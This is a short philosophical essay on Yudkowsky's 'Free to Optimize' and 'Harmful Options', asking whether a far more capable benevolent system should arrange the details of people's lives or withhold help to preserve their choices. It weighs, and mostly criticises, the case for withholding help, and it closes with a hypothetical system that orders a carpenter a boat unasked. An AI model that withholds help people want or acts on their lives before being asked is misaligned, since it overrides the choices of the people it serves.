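In "Free to Optimize", Yudkowsky argues that if a vastly more capable being arranged the details of each person's life, what happened to people would depend less and less on their own decisions, even if the being were kind. He would prefer such a being to improve the general conditions in which people live and leave them to make their own plans. For a boat builder, that might mean providing good timber, a warm shed and a river in which nobody drowns, but leaving the builder to make the boat.

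He also argues in "Harmful Options" that more options don't always help people. A builder who knows that a machine would finish her boat tonight has to turn that offer down every evening, which she never had to do before. This is the best argument for withholding help, because it applies even to people who never accept any. But a system that removed the option for her sake would also remove it for a fisherman who needs a boat to earn his living. She could instead tell the system not to offer, though she would still know that she could change her mind.

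Yudkowsky argues mostly from intuition and from games, which people choose to play and can stop playing when they like. Outside games, it is hard to separate general conditions from details. Ending cancer improves the conditions of life for everyone, but curing one woman's cancer is a detail, and she would hardly want a machine to leave it uncured so that her life would remain her own. His worry about details applies less to someone who asks for a speech, since asking is itself a decision. It applies more to systems that act before anyone has asked, such as the one that ordered the carpenter a boat because he was sharpening his tools.
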